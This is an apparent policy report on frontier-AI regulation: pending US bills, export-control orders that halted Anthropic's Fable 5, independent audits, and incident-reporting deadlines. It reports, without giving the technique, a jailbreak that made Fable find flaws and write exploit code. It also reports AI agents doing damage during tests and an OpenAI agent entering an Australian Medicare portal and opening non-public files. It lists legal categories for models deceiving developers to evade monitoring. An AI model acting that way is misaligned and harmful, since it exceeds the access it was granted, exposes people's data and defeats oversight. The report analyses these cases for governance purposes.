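| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Developers write their own plans for severe risks | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
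| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models | New version from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
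| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for federal approval | No release without approval | Introduced by Schiff |

Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a new model can break into hospital networks unaided. Today officials could ask the developer to wait, but the developer would not know what would happen if it refused. MONITOR would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it, even if the only reason for the delay was that the regulator was slow. Under SAFE, the secretary could block the release, and the developer would know which standard its model had failed. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary would have to show that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent to block the release. That protects developers better against arbitrary decisions, but a model that is dangerous only if misused might not meet this requirement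 until someone had misused it.

SAFE would also require testing before a company uses a model internally. This would close a gap in both China's filing and the June order, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did their damage during tests rather than after release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, a power that none of the other bills includes. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three current proposals, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, so for more than a year the government could halt models without the standards meant to guide that decision.

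Unlike the earlier drafts, none of the three current versions of the proposals overrides stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build models, and the July version of FRONTIER would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises this draft as much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. This is possible because existing powers such as export control, though crude, have few conditions attached.

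None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. The Super Intelligence Force has until about 1 February to send the president recommendations on oversight, so the administration may change its own review before Congress votes on a replacement.

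## Export controls and orders that stop a dual-use model

While those bills are pending, the US government's strongest power over a frontier model comes from export-control law, which was developed for goods such as machine tools and missile parts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power against two Anthropic models three days after their release.

### List, licence, buyer and letter

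Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell a rack of AI servers to a university in Malaysia. It looks up the servers in the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical specifications. The entry and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. The company must also check the buyer against lists of restricted parties and look for warning signs, such as BIS's standard example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

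An export licence is a form of approval, because the company can't ship the servers abroad from Texas unless BIS grants one. Unlike the approval of a drug or a Chinese chatbot, it depends on who receives the product. The company can sell the same servers to a university in Ohio without a licence. But it may need one to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in its own office, because the law treats this as an export to the employee's country (a "deemed export").

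A list can't cover every dangerous product, so BIS can also write to an individual company and require a licence for a particular item, even if the list doesn't. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly, for example to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows.

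### A model as an export

A developer that sends a model's weights to a data centre abroad gives the recipient a copy of the model, but foreign customers who use the model over the internet receive only its answers.

Before June 2026, BIS had not treated online access of this kind as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

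Online access also makes it harder to check the buyer. A shipping company can read the address on a crate, but an online service often knows little more than a customer's e-mail address, payment card and approximate location. These do not show whether someone in Chicago is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreign student, whom export law treats as a foreign person.

### The halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

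Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Officials had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald.

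Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

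Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The wording quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) instead required Anthropic to apply for a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic had no licence that Friday evening, so the requirement had the same effect as an order to suspend foreign access. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

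Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert cited by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used this power before. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter warned of this risk, according to Freifeld of Reuters, which saw a copy.

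Both grounds are open to challenge. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities are a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person.

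On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether models still on sale had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would get the restriction lifted.

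On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The legal restriction lasted 18 days, and the loss of service lasted about 19.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that the company would work with officials on "protocols and standards"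 for future models. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, he wrote on social media that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which describes product approval better than export control.

The government's evidence is still not public. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see which evaluation justified the order.

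Anthropic also says that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the halt did not stop attackers from obtaining anything in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and officials may have feared that the technique would work on harder targets.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI is not known to have received a letter like Anthropic's, but it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", Gold reported.

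Kessler's testimony helps explain why such a request is hard to refuse. It is also the clearest official statement that export controls back the voluntary review set out in Executive Order 14409. When a congressman doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the review.

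It is less clear who chose OpenAI's partners. The company's announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, says that it had shared their participation with the government. Sharing that information alone would have left the choice to OpenAI, but Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration approved the partners.

The government decided who could use Mythos 5. Lutnick's exemption covered specific organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model to check the company's software, but a Canadian company connected to the same grid would need a licence.

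Export law has long used lists of trusted buyers, and BIS publishes both the names of its "validated end users" and the criteria for qualifying. By contrast, De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access to frontier models at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. She wants developers to receive a written explanation of any restriction, a way to have it lifted and an appeal to a different authority. Excluded customers need similar protections, since a security firm left off the list may have to compete with firms that already have the model.

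### Weights in American, European and Chinese law

BIS had tried a more conventional control in January 2025, when, under President Biden, it put the weights of some advanced closed models on the control list. The control did not apply to open-weight models or to closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (King & Spalding). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The entry for model weights formally stayed on the list until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips took effect (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). As of early December, the American list has no entry for model weights.

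The November rule controls computing power, including power that customers rent over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule therefore raises some of the same doubts about legal authority as the letter to Anthropic, but companies can at least read it and comment on it.

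In the EU, the 2021 dual-use regulation applies in every member state, though national authorities issue most of the licences. Making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU counts as an export. The control list, as updated in 2025, has no specific entry for AI models. It covers software "specially designed" to create or control certain hacking tools, but a general model that is good at hacking probably doesn't qualify. Under Article 4, an authority can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, for instance because it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. These grounds are narrower than those Lutnick used. Unlike the AI Act, the regulation can restrict foreign sales of products such as the stadium cameras described earlier.

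China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services. It also lets the authorities notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included some kinds of AI, such as speech technology and personalised recommendation. The recommendation entry appears to cover TikTok's algorithm, and it gave Beijing a say over the app's sale.

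These controls largely don't cover published open weights. American export regulations don't apply to published software and technology, so a letter would come too late once the weights were public. The EU's control list exempts software "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further dissemination. Some open-weight licences limit who may use or redistribute a model, so it is debatable whether those models qualify. Chinese developers regularly publish weights worldwide, apparently without needing an export licence. These exemptions protect research and free speech, but they also let a developer avoid export controls by publishing its model's weights.

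### Speed without a pass mark

Commerce acted within three days of the release, without a standard or a published test result, whereas a European standard takes years to develop. If a new model could break into hospital networks unaided, few people would want officials to wait for a standards committee. Officials can also use an export order to respond to a danger that no committee has thought of.

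A developer can't prepare for a requirement it has never seen, whereas a Chinese chatbot company can read its pass marks in advance. The order came despite the thousands of hours testers had spent trying to break Fable's safeguards. The 99% blocking rate is Anthropic's own figure for one technique, and officials haven't said whether 95% would have been enough.

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model, because nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak. This is a good reason to grade jailbreaks by how serious they are. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company is drafting a scale with four criteria:

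- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The government could adopt such a scale, publish the score that triggers an order, and still act within days. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list.

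Critics in Congress focused on due process. Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need the interagency review that licences do. A letter without that review may be enough for the military-intelligence rule, but the four House members pointed out that the law requires an interagency process and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler told a Republican critic that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

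Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets out a transparent and fair process. It says officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak before the shutdown. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against this, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale and Anthropic says it could find the same flaws.

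Courts offer limited protection because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute ordinarily used to review federal agencies. A challenger therefore generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on the first ground, but the controls have since been lifted, which may have left the court with little to decide.

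Allied users had even less influence over the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, but under the letter its British staff needed a licence to use the model, the same requirement that applied to Russian intelligence officers. By contrast, the 2025 rule on weights had included an exception for companies from certain allied countries. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

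An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. A hospital in Melbourne that depends on an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight. It could avoid that risk by downloading an open model, very possibly a Chinese one.

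## Independent auditors and evaluators

When the Commerce Department halted Fable 5, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was, and outsiders lacked the evidence to judge who was right. Since July 2026, Illinois, California and the White House have each turned to independent auditors as a check on developers. Most of these audits will examine whether a company keeps its own promises rather than whether its models are safe.

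### Who can do the checking

A developer's own staff are best placed to find a problem because they know the model, can run it without safeguards and can read the logs of every earlier test. But their employer decides what to do about their findings and how to treat the people who report them. A new Illinois law partly addresses this by forbidding developers to retaliate against employees who disclose violations.

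A government institute such as CAISI doesn't depend on developers for revenue, and it can use people cleared to judge classified answers. However, it still needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that CAISI isn't independent of industry influence, partly because it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

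Private auditors and non-profit evaluators depend on developers even more. METR tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and publishes its findings, but Hatheway reports that it also receives computing credits from the labs it works with. Organisations without such a relationship often can't get full access. An evaluator that annoys a developer may therefore lose both a client and the means to do its work. Besides the finished model, an auditor needs the logs of every test run and permission to question the people who ran the tests. Otherwise it can't find out whether a developer ran a test five times and reported only the best result.

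An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with access much like an employee's. They might notice that managers had dropped a test to meet a launch date, which an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges are voluntary, and the timetable that both companies agreed with the White House in December covers outside auditors but not embedded evaluators. The draft SAFE AI Act would require the companies to accept embedded government evaluators.

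People who work alongside a company's staff every day may start to see things the company's way. The US nuclear regulator has long dealt with this problem because it stations inspectors at power plants. It moves them to another site after at most seven years, and they report to the regulator, not the plant's owner. An embedded AI evaluator would need similar protection, including an outside employer and the right to report findings without the developer's consent.

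### What Illinois, California and the White House have arranged

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Enacted; criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Auditors that want state designation | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX |
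| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act, and the controls meant to ensure it | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who pays | The developer, which hires the auditor | The audited company, at market rates | The company, which hires the auditor |
| Who sees the result | The public and two state offices, with redactions | The client; the law doesn't require publication | A committee of the company's board |
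| What follows a failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No direct penalty | The board committee must see that the company fixes the problem |

#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later.

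*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework for managing "catastrophic risk" that each large developer must publish and the auditor will work from. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. In the framework, the developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will reduce the risks and how it protects unreleased weights. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.

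The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* indicates that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. If so, officials may have to request the redacted passages, which are likely to interest them most.

The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or doesn't publish a required document. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The audit is not a deployment gate, because it happens once a year and a bad report doesn't take a model off the market.

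#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" but expressly does not require developers to hire one. The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria. Applicants will have to show that they have competent staff, disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and manage their conflicts of interest. Clients may pay a verification organization, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the result.

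A designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its funding. The agency must have procedures for suspending organisations for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit done to the state's standards, because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues them over harm.

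The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In the press release reproduced in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), Newsom urged the federal government to follow with national rules. India's cybersecurity agency already keeps a list of approved security auditors.

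#### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September contains the "self-policing" President Trump asked for. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method.

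The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the president's task force. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then. Semafor reported the same deadline for auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

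Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the December 31 deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for completing an audit, and that a company faces no penalty for missing it. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess.

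*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

### Keeping a promise and passing a test

Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises in its framework to have every new model attempt a simulated break-in to a company's network 20 times before release. If the model succeeds more than ten times, Larkfield will offer it only to vetted customers. Its latest model succeeds nine times. Two managers sign the result, as the framework requires, and Larkfield releases the model to everyone.

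An auditor checks Larkfield's logs, signatures and protection of the weights, and finds that Larkfield has done everything it promised. Larkfield publishes a clean report.

A government laboratory then tests the same model against an outside standard, under which a model fails if it breaks in on more than 10% of attempts. No such standard is in force today. The testers give the model better tools and 200 attempts. It breaks in 120 times, or 60%, so it fails.

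Both results are correct. The auditor had no grounds to object to Larkfield's 50% threshold, which the company was free to choose, or to its use of only 20 attempts, although a sample that small is unreliable. A model with a true success rate of 60% has about a one in four chance of succeeding 10 or fewer times in 20. A stricter company could fail the audit with a model that can't break into anything if it forgot one of the signatures its framework required.

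Audits in Illinois will mainly check companies against their own frameworks, because the Act requires companies to follow them. Audits under the White House accord will do the same. The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and the company decides what is intended. California's audits could come closer to applying outside standards. SB 813 also defines audits as checks of internal controls, but the state will judge auditors partly on how well they can assess a system's risks and choose the measurements for doing so. Working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies will help identify standards.

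Auditing a company against its own policy is still useful. Without an audit, nobody outside Larkfield would know whether it had run the 20 attempts. A manager who expects an auditor to read the logs is also less likely to skip a test in the week before a launch. But a buyer should treat the clean report as evidence that Larkfield followed its policy, not as a finding about the model.

### What accountants and product testers have learned

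In all three arrangements, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Listed companies have long bought financial audits in much the same way, sometimes with bad results. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting and requires the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. It also set up a regulator that inspects auditors' work. In about 46% of the audits inspected in 2023, the auditor still hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. SB 813 lets California suspend an AI auditor, but it doesn't provide for officials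 to re-examine a sample of each auditor's work.

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

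California's ban on payment by result would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, because auditors who want next year's contract have a reason to be lenient even without a bonus. The pressure could be worse in frontier AI. An accounting firm has thousands of possible clients, but the accord has six signatories, so a specialist auditor that falls out with one could lose a sixth of its market.

Qualified people are also scarce. Hatheway writes that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, about a year and a half separates the Illinois law's passage from the first audits. The accord's signatories gave themselves four weeks from the announcement of the deadline. Large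 accounting firms could fill part of the gap, since they know how to sample records and spot a missing signature. But they would have to hire specialists to judge whether a hacking test was thorough, much as they already use actuaries to check an insurer's reserves.

The hardest part of financial auditing to replace in AI is an agreed standard. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to detailed rules for auditors, and companies must follow a separate set of rules for measuring debts and profits in their accounts. AI auditors can borrow much of the first set but have no equivalent of the second. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It helps a buyer find an auditor competent to assess how a company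 manages AI, but not one who can tell whether a model is dangerous.

Accredited product testing is a better model for that job. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory can carry out a particular test properly, and laboratories often measure identical samples to see whether their results agree. AI evaluators could likewise test the same AI model on the same tasks and compare results. If one evaluator found a 20% success rate and another found 60%, a regulator would know not to rely on either result until the evaluators had explained the difference.

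Testing has to involve the product itself, though. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling them with industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants. The EU now requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years. An AI auditor who examines only Larkfield's paperwork, or a copy of the model that Larkfield has prepared for the audit, could be fooled in the same way.

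These weaknesses don't justify waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits. American securities law began to require audited accounts in the 1930s, which created demand for auditing standards, and accountants adopted their first full set of generally accepted standards only in the late 1940s. But the Illinois legislature could fix the worst conflict of interest before 2028. The state can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the Act. If legislators extended that fee to pay for audits and let the state assign the auditors, a developer could no longer replace an auditor for being too strict.

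## What developers must report, and how fast

Between annual audits, an authority knows mostly what developers choose to tell it or are required to report. Depending on the law, developers must submit test results before a release, publish documents about their models and safety rules, or notify an authority when something goes wrong.

### What officials can do with each report

Test results are most useful if officials get them before the release and have the power to delay it, but few places outside China meet both conditions. The 2023 US reporting rule gave officials red-teaming results but no power to act on them, and the EU's Model Report may not reach the AI Office until the day of release. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the frontier AI law in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their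 results and the role of outside evaluators "before, or concurrently with" the release. State officials may therefore first see the results when the public does.

Published frameworks make a company's promises enforceable in court. SB 53 defines a large developer by the same revenue and computing thresholds as Illinois's law. Such a developer must publish a framework on ten subjects and follow it. It may change the framework, including by loosening a danger threshold, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it has removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

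From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes most of the same requirements and adds a registration duty. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is formally a deployment gate, but the statement covers only the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

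An incident report lets an authority warn other possible victims, start an investigation and look for patterns across companies. Authorities' powers to act on a report vary. In the EU, a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing about an incident with a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a repair or take a model offline. The office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028.

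### Who must be told, and by when

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems (first duties from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Set by each member state |
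| EU Code of Practice, for signatories with the largest models | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None in the code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching Article 55 |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
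| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (since November 2025) | An incident rated "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of a million people's data | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
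| India's CERT-In directions of 2022 | Any of a list of cyber incidents, including unauthorised access and attacks on AI systems | 6 hours after noticing the incident or hearing of it | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both |

The Asian deadlines are much shorter because they come from ordinary cybersecurity law. An operator has to report only that someone broke in or that a system failed, which it can often establish within hours. It doesn't have to work out whether an AI model caused a death. But a chatbot that explained how to make a poison would not normally trigger a report under either country's rules, since no computer system would have been harmed.

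CERT-In published new AI auditing guidelines in early November 2026 that repeat the six-hour deadline. The guidelines bind only the auditors on the agency's approved list, as Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported, but the 2022 directions already bind companies.

The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. A company that reports late might argue that it had discovered only odd log entries and was still investigating. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours also start once the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In the EU, the deadline for a high-risk system can start running when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital knew about a fatal error for a week before telling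 the software company, the company might have only three of its ten days left. It may then send an incomplete report and finish it later.

After their first report, signatories of the EU code must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for cases they have missed.

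Neither the EU nor the two American states have made it easy to tell which incidents count. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft in an overview written after the Digital Omnibus changed the dates. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. The two American states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalties apply only to large ones, so a start-up below the revenue threshold can ignore the duty without risking a fine under either act.

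### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

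The EU code comes closest to requiring a prompt report. OpenAI has signed it, and signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved (BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the same deadline). If OpenAI learned this between 1 and 31 August, its report was due between 6 August and 5 September. OpenAI could have argued that a breach with minor effects wasn't serious, and the code gives officials little basis for refuting this. The report would also have gone to the EU, not to the Australian government.

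Under SB 53, the 15 days would have ended between 16 August and 15 September, but probably no report was due at all. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
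- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Medicare case, and its effects were far too small to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which defines the term as Illinois's law does. Only the last of the four kinds of incident could apply, and only if the agent had deceived OpenAI as well as breaking into the portal. New York will use the same four definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would not have led to a report either, and neither would a shorter one.

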